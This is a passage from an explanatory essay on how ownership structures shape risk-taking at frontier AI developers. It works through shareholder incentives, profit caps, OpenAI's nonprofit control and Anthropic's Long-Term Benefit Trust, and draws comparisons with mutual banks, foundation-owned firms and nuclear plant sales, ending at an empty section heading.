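Once a developer goes public, its shareholders are likely to include pension funds and index funds, which buy shares in almost every large listed company. A catastrophe at one company could damage the others they own, so these investors may want the developer to be more careful than a venture fund would. Institutions now own nearly 80% of American shares, up from a little over 5%, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

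*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) illustrates the conflict with a small bank worth $1 million. A manager owns half of it, and diversified shareholders own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank and cutting the other companies' values by 10%. On average, the manager gains $100,000 and the diversified shareholders lose $900,000.

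The diversified shareholders could not avoid the loss by selling their shares in the bank. If they sold, they would lose $1 million on average, because their other investments would suffer the same damage and they would miss the bank's profits. The bank's share price would therefore rise when it adopted the strategy, even though most of its owners would be worse off. Armour and Gordon point out that paying managers in shares, which normally aligns their interests with the owners', makes this conflict worse.

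Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of shares in an AI developer and $1 trillion of shares in other companies. The developer is considering a step with a 99% chance of raising its value by 5% and a 1% chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would wipe out the developer and cut the value of the fund's other shares by 10%.

| | Shares in the developer | Other shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (99%) | +$0.5 billion | $0 | +$0.5 billion |
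| Catastrophe (1%) | −$10 billion | −$100 billion | −$110 billion |
| Average | +$0.4 billion | −$1 billion | −$0.6 billion |

A shareholder who owned only the developer would take this step if the chance of catastrophe were below 4.8%. The diversified fund would take it only if the chance were below about 0.45%, so its other investments make it roughly ten times as cautious.

This caution depends on the assumption that only the developer gains from success. If success also made other companies more productive and raised their value by 0.1%, the fund would gain another $1 billion and would favor the step. A fund that owns the whole market therefore has reason to want AI to spread quickly as well as safely.

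The fund's losses also differ from society's. A disaster that killed many people in poor countries might barely affect share prices. Even human extinction would cost the fund only the $1.01 trillion it owns, so on financial grounds it would accept an extinction risk of up to about one in 2,000 for the same 5% gain in the developer's value.

Climate change offers some evidence that diversified owners do act on such interests. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, imagines BlackRock, the asset manager, forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. If their share prices fell by 20%, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares but avoid an estimated $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of its portfolio, based on a standard climate model.

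Condon calls this calculation an oversimplification, but large investors have put pressure on oil companies. By 2019, 360 of them, with $34 trillion in assets, had joined a campaign for emissions cuts. That year, investors withdrew 39 climate proposals before a shareholder vote, which usually means the company had agreed to do something. But some companies may have agreed only to publish more information, and the investors often argued that their demands would benefit the oil companies too. Shareholders would find it harder to argue that a costly delay would benefit an AI developer.

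### Why diversified owners seldom intervene

The fund in the example would gain about $600 million on average by stopping the dangerous step. But if the developer is worth $1 trillion, the fund owns only 1% of it and must persuade many other shareholders. Every other diversified shareholder would benefit from a successful campaign even without helping, so each has a reason to leave the work to someone else.

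The fund's managers would gain much less than its investors. If they charge 0.1% of assets a year, saving the investors $600 million would earn the managers only $600,000 a year. Armour and Gordon add that clients judge managers against competing managers. A market-wide disaster would hurt every large fund, so a manager who failed to prevent one would not necessarily look worse than the rest.

In *The Future of Disclosure*, Coffee (2021) expects investors who own the whole market to resist companies that impose costs on others, but notes that hedge funds and other less diversified investors take a different view. These less diversified investors often campaign hardest, because they own enough of one company to profit from a rise in its share price.

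A fund manager who did want to intervene might face legal trouble. Kahan and Rock (2023) argue that sacrificing one company's profits to benefit a wider portfolio would conflict with large asset managers' business model and their duties to clients. A manager like BlackRock runs many separate funds, and a client whose money is all in an energy fund would lose if BlackRock sacrificed oil companies' profits. Condon accepts this conflict but points out that a pension fund avoids it because all its members share the same portfolio.

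Shareholders also have limited power over what a company does. Fox and Patel (2024), in *Investor Preferences and Corporate Behavior*, doubt that investors can effectively use their votes to make a company sacrifice profits. Founders may hold special shares with extra votes. The shares Anthropic sold in November were only about 7.5% of the total, and OpenAI is not on the stock market, so index funds have little say over either company. *Controlling Externalities* (2021) concludes that shareholders who do control a company typically have weak financial reasons to limit the harm it does to others, which makes government regulation more important.

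Enriques and Romano propose that corporate law give investors with broad portfolios more influence over the few "central" companies that could cause an economy-wide catastrophe, while most companies would continue to maximize their own value. A leading AI developer might qualify as central. But the proposal would work only if those investors expected AI disasters to cost them more than rapid progress would earn them.

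Armour and Gordon would instead make directors of the most important banks personally liable for negligence when their bank suffers very large losses. Shareholders could sue on the bank's behalf, and the threat of a lawsuit would restore some of the caution that pay in shares and options is meant to overcome. They do not extend this to all companies, because ordinary liability works better when a company injures people directly, as in an oil spill.

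A frontier developer could injure people directly, for example if its AI helped someone cause a pandemic. It could also cause harm that spreads more like a banking crisis, if a model that thousands of firms depend on failed. Personal liability might make directors more careful about both risks, but only if courts could still hear the case after the disaster.

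## Profit caps, nonprofit control and public benefit status

A company can also restrain its owners through its founding documents. It can cap the profits investors receive, give control to a nonprofit or trust, or register as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A cap limits what investors can gain from a risk, while nonprofit or trust control changes who decides whether to take it. Public benefit status changes what the directors may consider. A company can have any of these without the others. OpenAI, for example, dropped its profit cap in 2025 but stayed under nonprofit control.

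### What a cap does to a gamble

The venture fund described earlier preferred a bold plan, with a 5% chance of returning 100 times its money, to a safe plan that was certain to return three times. The bold plan's average return was five times. Capping returns at 50 times the investment would cut that average to 2.5 times, so the fund would choose the safe plan. A cap of 100 times would not change its choice, because the bold plan never pays more than that.

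Let p be the bold plan's chance of success, s the multiple that the safe plan returns, and c a cap that lies between s and the bold plan's full return. Investors then prefer the safe plan if

p · c < s

In this example the threshold is a cap of 60 times the investment. A riskier plan, with a 1% chance of returning 500 times the investment, has the same average return of five times, but investors would reject it under any cap below 300 times. A cap therefore has the most effect on plans with a small chance of a very large return.

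An investor who has reached the cap resembles a lender, who receives a fixed sum however well the company does. In the earlier bet, the owners of a $200 billion company could gain $10 billion or lose everything. Investors at their cap would receive none of the $10 billion, so they would refuse the bet however small the chance of catastrophe. But a high cap does little to discourage such bets while a company is small. An investor who bought shares when a company was worth $10 billion would reach a cap of 100 times the investment only once the company was worth $1 trillion, even if it issued no more shares.

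Someone also has to receive the profits above the cap. Suppose they go to a nonprofit, and the fund has invested $10 million.

| Average payout | Safe plan | Bold plan, capped at 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $30 million | $25 million |
| Nonprofit | $0 | $25 million |
| Total | $30 million | $50 million |

The investors now prefer the safe plan, but the nonprofit receives money only if the bold plan succeeds. If the nonprofit controls the company and cares mainly about raising money for its charitable work, it will choose the bold plan more eagerly than uncapped investors would. A cap makes the company more cautious only if the people in charge do not want the profits above the cap, or care more about the people a disaster would hurt.

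A cap also limits profit regardless of danger, so it discourages a long-shot cancer drug as much as an equally profitable plan that endangers the public. If a project has a 5% chance of success, investors need a success to return at least 20 times their money just to break even on average. A cap below that would leave many worthwhile projects without funding.

Even a severe cap doesn't make investors count other people's losses. If the owners in the earlier bet could keep only $1 billion of the $10 billion, the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept would fall from 4.8% to about 0.5%, which is still above the 0.2% maximum that society should accept.

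### OpenAI's cap and its nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), its directors came to think that donations could not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and said it expected to set lower caps for later ones. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

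That first cap was too high to discourage a gamble like the bold plan, though it could have helped share an enormous profit. To discourage such gambles, OpenAI relied more on the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's directors apparently owned little or none of the business, and their duty was to its mission of building safe AI that benefits all of humanity. The company told investors that its mission took precedence over profit, and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

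The board tested its control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board but was not on the call dismissing Altman, resigned in protest. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, but learned of the decision only moments before the public.

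Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. When OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, a director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, signed a letter threatening to follow them. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and all but one of its members left.

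The investors could not vote to reverse the dismissal, but Microsoft, one of those investors, could offer the staff jobs. The value of the company the nonprofit controlled depended on employees who were free to leave, and many of them had a financial stake in its growth. If the staff had left, the board could have kept control of the company, but the work would have continued at Microsoft.

The episode is weaker evidence of whether a nonprofit board would sacrifice profits for safety. News reports at the time said the directors worried that Altman was commercializing AI too quickly, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed his firing to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. A board that could show its staff clear evidence of danger might have kept the support of more of them. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha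 McCauley, drew a more pessimistic lesson and wrote in 2024 that AI companies should not govern themselves.

### How the cap ended

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to remove both its profit cap and the nonprofit's control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the cap. This shows how hard it is for one company to keep a cap, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival will accept one only in exchange for something else, such as a lower price.

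The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had to approve the change. After discussions with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The foundation received 26% of the company, while Microsoft held 27% and other investors and staff held 47%. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the company's valuation reaches a certain level. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion.

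The change had mixed effects on incentives. Investors can now gain without limit from a successful gamble. But the foundation exchanged a claim on profits above the cap for shares that are valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, so it has more to lose if a gamble fails. On financial grounds it should now accept about the same risks as any other shareholder, apart from the small extra push of the warrant. Its directors can still put the mission ahead of money, and the attorneys general insisted on several powers and duties that help them do so:

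- The foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but the foundation chooses the replacements.
- It can veto some major transactions and any change to the company's public purpose.
- Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
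- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

The last condition is unusually strong because it requires directors to give profit no weight. Directors still have to decide which questions are about safety, but Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply to many AI projects. If OpenAI's directors ignore it, the attorneys general can intervene, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, resources or political influence to do so effectively. Law professor Roberto Tallarita has also warned that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits well.

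The foundation has limited independence from the company it controls. All but one of its directors, including Altman, initially also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The attorneys general tried to limit this problem by requiring the safety committee's chair to stay off the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. But Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to overrule management to stop a release.

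Elon Musk, who helped found the nonprofit, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaking a founding agreement. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Axios expected OpenAI to publish its own prospectus before Anthropic went public, but in November OpenAI was still raising money privately.

### What public benefit status permits

OpenAI's rule on safety goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Neither the statute nor any court has specified how much weight each should receive. Directors could legally give profit a weight of a third or a fifth, as Fried and Reiter point out, or nine-tenths.

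Suppose that delaying a model for more testing would cost a developer's shareholders $2 billion. The tests would remove a 0.05% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which would also wipe out the company's $1.3 trillion value. In expectation, the delay would prevent $5 billion of harm to society but save the shareholders only $650 million. Directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully either delay the model or release it on time.

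Directors of an ordinary company can also make modest or occasional sacrifices of profit. Public benefit status matters more when the sacrifice is large, obvious or repeated. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. He says that refusing such a high offer would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk would run the platform badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

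But nobody is likely to force directors to use this freedom. A court will uphold their decision if they are informed, have no personal interest in it, and have chosen something that some people of sound judgment would approve. Even if they fail that test, directors without a conflict of interest generally owe no damages. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people who might be harmed in a disaster cannot.

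Shareholders of an unlisted company need at least 2% of the shares to bring such a case, or about $25 billion worth at OpenAI. At a listed company like Anthropic, $2 million worth is enough. Going public therefore made it much easier for shareholders to challenge Anthropic's directors, but someone with $2 million invested is more likely to want the company to make profits than to give them up.

A few other listed companies are public benefit corporations, including the glasses maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. ABC News notes that all of them are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, so their experience is a poor guide to how directors will behave when caution costs billions of dollars.

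### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic did not think public benefit status was enough. Its article *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to serve it. In 2023 the company therefore set up a trust whose members would have no financial stake in it and would eventually choose most of its board.

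Anthropic kept the trust when it went public in November 2026. It also gave its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters as long as at least three of them stay involved. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, four of which show how the company separates votes from profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
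|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides the other three. According to the prospectus, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." They have a say if most of the founders cannot agree, because the votes of the founders' share are then divided in the same proportions as the public's. Otherwise, dissatisfied shareholders can sell their shares, complain or sue.

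Special voting shares are fairly common. Nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because the votes belong to the special share, so a founder could give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and still help control the company. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth more than $20 billion, and has pledged to give away 80% of them.

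Founders who have given away most of their shares lose less when they delay a profitable model, but they also lose less if a disaster destroys the company. Their decisions would then depend more on their values and judgment than on money. The good they expect their donations to do could still influence them, much as profits above a cap can tempt the nonprofit that receives them.

The trust's share in Anthropic pays no dividends and would receive nothing if the company closed, so the trust does not profit when a gamble succeeds. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the trust has fewer direct powers than the foundation. Fried and Reiter found that the trust could not veto major transactions and was entitled only to advance notice of some of them. It influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors.

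The trust has to fill its seats to use that influence. One of its four seats was vacant in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left six directors, and the trust's three appointees could lose a tied vote because the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. An earlier charter had limited the trust further. It allowed some decisions to require either the approval of a director chosen by investors or the votes of 61% of the directors, and the trust's four seats make up only 57% of the board. Anthropic had removed that provision by October, but an unpublished agreement with investors may contain similar limits.

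The trust has seats for five trustees, who elect their successors. In October the four trustees were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks designed for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. One of the first trustees was a safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Trustees who choose directors do not all need to be AI specialists, and Bernanke knows a great deal about rare financial disasters. But without a specialist among them, they may have trouble telling whether their directors are asking the right questions.

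It is also unclear who would make the final decision on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such questions. The board has a safety and risk committee, but OpenAI's committee has a clearer public mandate to halt a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

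### How shareholders could override the trust

The lawyers who designed the trust gave shareholders what they called a "failsafe". A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without its consent, and the majority required grows over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch, because it could presumably let shareholders dismiss the trustees and replace the directors they chose.

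AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that outsiders could not judge the trust's power without knowing how large that majority was. The post by loops found no such mechanism in the October 2026 charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. An automated check on Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a threshold of 85% of shareholders' votes since late 2024, with another route that depends on the founders' shares. The automated check is weak evidence, and the listing may have changed the terms.

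The founders' new share matters more than the exact percentage needed to override the trust. If that share counts in the vote, outside shareholders have at most 49.9% and cannot override the trust without the founders. If the threshold is 85%, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes as well. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with employees' help. In May, Fried and Reiter had expected a stock market listing to dilute the founders' influence over the kill switch, but the company gave the founders a share whose voting power new stock cannot dilute.

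The trust may therefore be well protected from public shareholders but not from the people who run the company. This is reassuring if the main danger is investors demanding faster releases, but less so if the founders themselves become too willing to take risks, perhaps because they think a rival will otherwise build something worse.

The balance of power would shift toward the trust if enough founders left. Their special share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. That would make it harder to take over the board quickly, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

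### Insulation from investors

Most other frontier developers have nothing like these arrangements. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Google put its motto, "Don't be evil," in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding. xAI, now part of SpaceX, began as a public benefit corporation but gave up the status in 2024.

Defenders of insulation argue that a company can accept losses for safety only if investors cannot punish it for doing so. In the earlier example, a $2 billion delay would cost shareholders $1.35 billion more than it saved them but benefit society. Shareholders who cared only about their returns in that company would vote for directors who opposed the delay. The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust can keep directors who support such a delay.

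But insulation from investors only gives the people in charge more freedom. The founders who control Meta and SpaceX are also free to ignore investors who want less risk. Frazier calls Anthropic's system "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its trustees. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology policy at Cornell University, told ABC News that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Even then, outsiders might struggle to judge the result, because a company can describe almost any successful AI product as good for humanity. In *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), Gadinis therefore argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery."

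Fried and Reiter object instead that people insulated from investors may do too much. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it made a largely independent board responsible for protecting the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Some American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board wanted.

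They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board endangered the investors' money and Altman still ended up in charge. Several researchers known for caution, including Sutskever, later left to start competitors. The comparison is a useful warning that a board can lose even when it has the legal right to act. But two cases can't show how often that happens, and people leave AI companies for many reasons. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

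They think Anthropic's kill switch makes such a crisis less likely, because trustees who fear dismissal will avoid extreme decisions. The same fear could stop trustees from making an extreme decision when one is necessary. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, but investors would first have to agree that the danger was real. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, experts disagreed widely about the chance of extinction, so a small but serious risk might not persuade a large majority of shareholders to accept heavy losses.

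A lack of money can also weaken legal independence. Tallarita argued after OpenAI's crisis that even creative forms of governance "will struggle to tame the profit motive" while AI companies need so much investment. SoftBank helped end OpenAI's profit cap without needing a vote, because it could refuse to invest.

Anthropic is less exposed to that threat for now. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private sale. Together with the $131 billion it had in October, that could pay for about three and a half years of computing at the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, even without any revenue. But its computing bills may grow, and some suppliers also have influence through financing and share ownership. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing for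 it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and had agreed to provide up to another $10 billion in financing under certain conditions.

Staff can be even harder to replace than funding. Employees who own shares usually gain from faster growth, and in 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to a company outside its nonprofit board's control. Staff who care about safety can use the same threat against reckless managers, but only if enough of them are willing to give up those gains. If they leave for a developer with weaker safeguards, the company they left may become more cautious, but the public may not be much safer.

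## Whether nonprofit, mutual and foundation owners take fewer risks

OpenAI and Anthropic are only two companies, and both changed their structures recently, so they cannot show whether an unusual owner makes a company more careful. Older industries such as banking and insurance offer better comparisons, because companies with very different owners have done the same work for decades, and some have changed owners in that time.

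### Savings banks and insurers

American savings banks take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers. Some have shareholders, while others are mutuals, which belong to their depositors. In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Esty (1997) expected the shareholder-owned banks to take more risk because shareholders can gamble with depositors' money, as in Jensen and Meckling's theory. A mutual's depositors are also its owners, so gambling with deposits would put the owners' own money at risk.

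But depositors seldom use their power as owners. Most either don't vote or sign their votes over to the managers, as Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) explain in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*. A mutual's managers are therefore hard to remove, and they hold no shares that would gain value if a risky loan paid off. They do best by keeping the bank in business and collecting their salaries. Economists have usually criticized them for being overpaid or inefficient, and rarely for being reckless.

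Esty studied savings banks from 1982 to 1988, when many became insolvent. Profits varied more at shareholder-owned banks than at mutuals. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership put more money into risky assets, and their profits became less steady. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997) follows two banks that were similar until 1983. One converted and only then adopted a riskier strategy, which eventually ruined it. The bank still paid substantial sums to its controlling shareholders.

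Comparing a bank before and after it converts rules out some explanations, such as a difference in location. But managers who already wanted to take risks may have converted to raise the money for them. Balla and colleagues also write that regulators in the 1980s encouraged weak mutuals to convert because the banks needed new capital. A bank close to failure has more reason to gamble than a healthy one, so some of the extra risk may have come from the banks' poor condition.

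The difference between the two kinds of bank reappeared in the next crisis. Balla and colleagues examined 1,160 savings banks with less than $10 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2013, 11.5% of the shareholder-owned banks had failed, compared with 2.3% of the mutuals.

Part of that gap reflects other differences, such as how much capital the banks had and how far local house prices fell. After allowing for these, Balla and colleagues calculated that an average bank had about a 2.5% chance of failing. Treating all the banks as shareholder-owned raised the figure to about 4.4%.

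This adjustment may hide some of the effect of ownership, because it also accounts for the kinds of loans each bank had made. Loans to property developers were the riskiest kind, and during the boom mutuals increased the share of their assets in these loans by 1.8 percentage points less than shareholder-owned banks did. Among banks under one federal supervisor, only three mutuals had more than a fifth of their assets in such loans, compared with 55 shareholder-owned banks, 16 of which failed.

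Mutuals also grew more slowly and relied less on deposits bought through brokers, which regulators associate with risk. But on a fourth measure, which compares a bank's capital with the swings in its earnings, the mutuals' advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for banks that had left the sample.

The pattern is similar in insurance. *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures* (Lamm-Tennant and Starks, 1993) compared the loss ratios of American property and liability insurers, which measure claims against premiums. The ratios varied more at shareholder-owned insurers, which also did relatively more business in the riskier types of insurance and the riskier states. The risky business may have attracted shareholder-owned companies, because insuring against unpredictable losses takes a lot of capital and an insurer that can sell shares can raise it more easily. The results therefore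 do not show that shareholders made these insurers careless. Some risky business is also necessary, such as insuring homes in places with hurricanes.

### Companies that belong to foundations

A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, and others own Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland. These industrial foundations are nonprofit bodies whose main purpose is usually to preserve a company. The founder permanently gives the foundation shares in the company, so later generations of the family cannot sell them. The foundation has no owners who could demand dividends.

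*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, with equity funding 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at the other companies. They were also less likely to close or merge, and 30% survived past age 40, compared with 10% of the others.

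Foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees compared with 38 for the average Danish company in the data. After allowing for size, industry and profits, the gap in owners' capital was 11 percentage points. It fell to eight points among large companies and six in comparison with family firms. Foundation-owned companies were also not clearly less likely than family firms to close or merge. Much of the apparent benefit of foundation ownership may therefore come from having a long-term owner of any kind.

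Another problem with the survival figures, which Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge, is that founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has already succeeded. Suppose only 20% of companies reach age 20, and half of those reach 40. A new company would have a 10% chance of reaching 40, while a company that joined a foundation at 20 would have a 50% chance even if the foundation changed nothing.

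A later *Corrigendum* disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for the research. Their grant agreements guaranteed the researchers' freedom. Some support also comes from lenders, who have their own money at stake. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that banks give better loan terms to listed companies controlled by a foundation than to those controlled by a family or an institutional investor.

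Lenders care about repayment, though, and a company can repay its loans reliably while endangering strangers. Low debt does not show how carefully a drug maker tests its drugs. Low debt does leave owners with more to lose, but the difference is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. With $100 billion of assets, a typical foundation-owned company would have $52 billion of its owners' money at stake, compared with $42 billion for a company with other owners. If it could cause $10 trillion of harm, that $52 billion would still equal only about 0.5% of the harm.

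### Investment banks that stopped being partnerships

For much of the twentieth century, the managing partners of a Wall Street investment bank could lose their personal fortunes if it failed. From the 1970s, the banks became corporations or took other limited-liability forms, often by selling shares to the public. When Bear Stearns planned this change in 1985, an analyst told *The New York Times* that partnerships were more prudent because the partners were risking "their own money."

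*Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) tested this by looking at the banks' clients. A bank that manages a share sale typically buys the shares from the client and resells them, so it can lose money if it misjudges their value. The study compared six banks with rivals that handled a similar amount of business, over the four years before and the four years after the six changed form.

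The banks that changed took on riskier clients. Relative to their rivals, the share of the first-time stock offerings they handled that came from young companies rose by 13 percentage points, and the share from technology companies rose by 11. Companies that issued bonds through them had credit ratings about one notch lower.

The banks took more risk without becoming less careful. Their new clients were no more likely to do badly in the long run, and the time between announcing an offering and completing it did not shrink. Young companies also gained easier access to capital, which Diao and colleagues count as a benefit that stricter personal liability could endanger.

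Six banks are a small sample, and each chose when to change its form. Most changed because they needed money for their trading businesses, a reason that had little to do with their choice of clients. But Goldman Sachs changed after it lost heavily on bonds in 1994 and several partners withdrew their capital, and a bank recovering from losses might seek riskier, better-paid work whatever its form. Diao and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that the change of form was the cause.

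They also checked investment banks that went public without changing their owners' liability, and did not find the same pattern. This suggests that freeing partners from personal losses mattered more than listing on the stock market. Falato and Scharfstein (2025), in *The Stock Market and Bank Risk‐Taking*, reached a different conclusion about banks that hold deposits. Using confidential ratings from bank supervisors, they found that these banks became riskier after going public, and that the added risk improved their results in the short term but harmed them later. Risk rose more at banks whose investors cared more about short-term performance.

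*Are Listed Banks Riskier Than Private Banks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) raises the possibility that aggressive managers are more likely to take a bank public, in which case going public may not be what causes the extra risk. Falato and Scharfstein reduce this problem by comparing the newly listed banks with others that applied to go public and then withdrew. Both groups wanted a listing, so the comparison is fair as long as the banks withdrew for reasons unrelated to their willingness to take risks.

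### Nuclear plants that were no less safe after their sale

The record of American nuclear plants is evidence that the pursuit of profit does not always make companies less careful. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

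Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear plants that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions by the regulator became less frequent at the sold plants, and workers received less radiation. The plants also produced more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they provide no evidence that safety got worse.

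As Hausman explains, a nuclear plant costs a lot to build and little to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. If a reactor earned $600,000 a day above its running costs, a 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $18 million. If an extra $1 million of maintenance a year cut the annual chance of such a shutdown by ten percentage points, it would save an independent owner an average of $1.8 million a year. A regulated utility might recover most of its losses by charging customers more. If it recovered 80%, the same maintenance would save it only $360,000 a year, so the utility would not pay for it.

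The reactor sales mainly changed who paid when a plant stopped working, which gave profit-seeking owners a reason to maintain plants better. Most of the utilities that sold reactors had shareholders too, so the sales don't show what happens when a profit-seeking owner replaces a nonprofit.

This depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep running a damaged reactor and collecting revenue. Hausman expects that the results might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant near the end of its life, where the owner has little future income to protect.

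Later work casts doubt on how much safety improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, measured safety by emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in earlier studies' data and methods. The estimated benefit became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

The buyers may also have been better operators. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, and that after the sales fewer companies owned the reactors. A company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one plant to the others. There is therefore good evidence that the sales did no obvious harm, but weaker evidence that they made plants safer or that the desire for profit was the reason.

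None of this measures the danger of a meltdown. An owner with an excellent record on fires and shutdowns could still have no financial reason to reduce that danger. Suppose spending another $1 million a year would halve a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident that did $100 billion of damage to the public. The spending would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year. But if the owner could lose only $5 billion, partly because the law caps its liability, it would save an average of only $250,000 a year, less than the $1 million it spent.

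The results of the bank studies may also not apply to rare harms that fall mainly on other people. Savings banks fail often enough for researchers to count the failures, and a failure is a loss that managers can easily foresee and badly want to avoid.

### When the owner makes a difference

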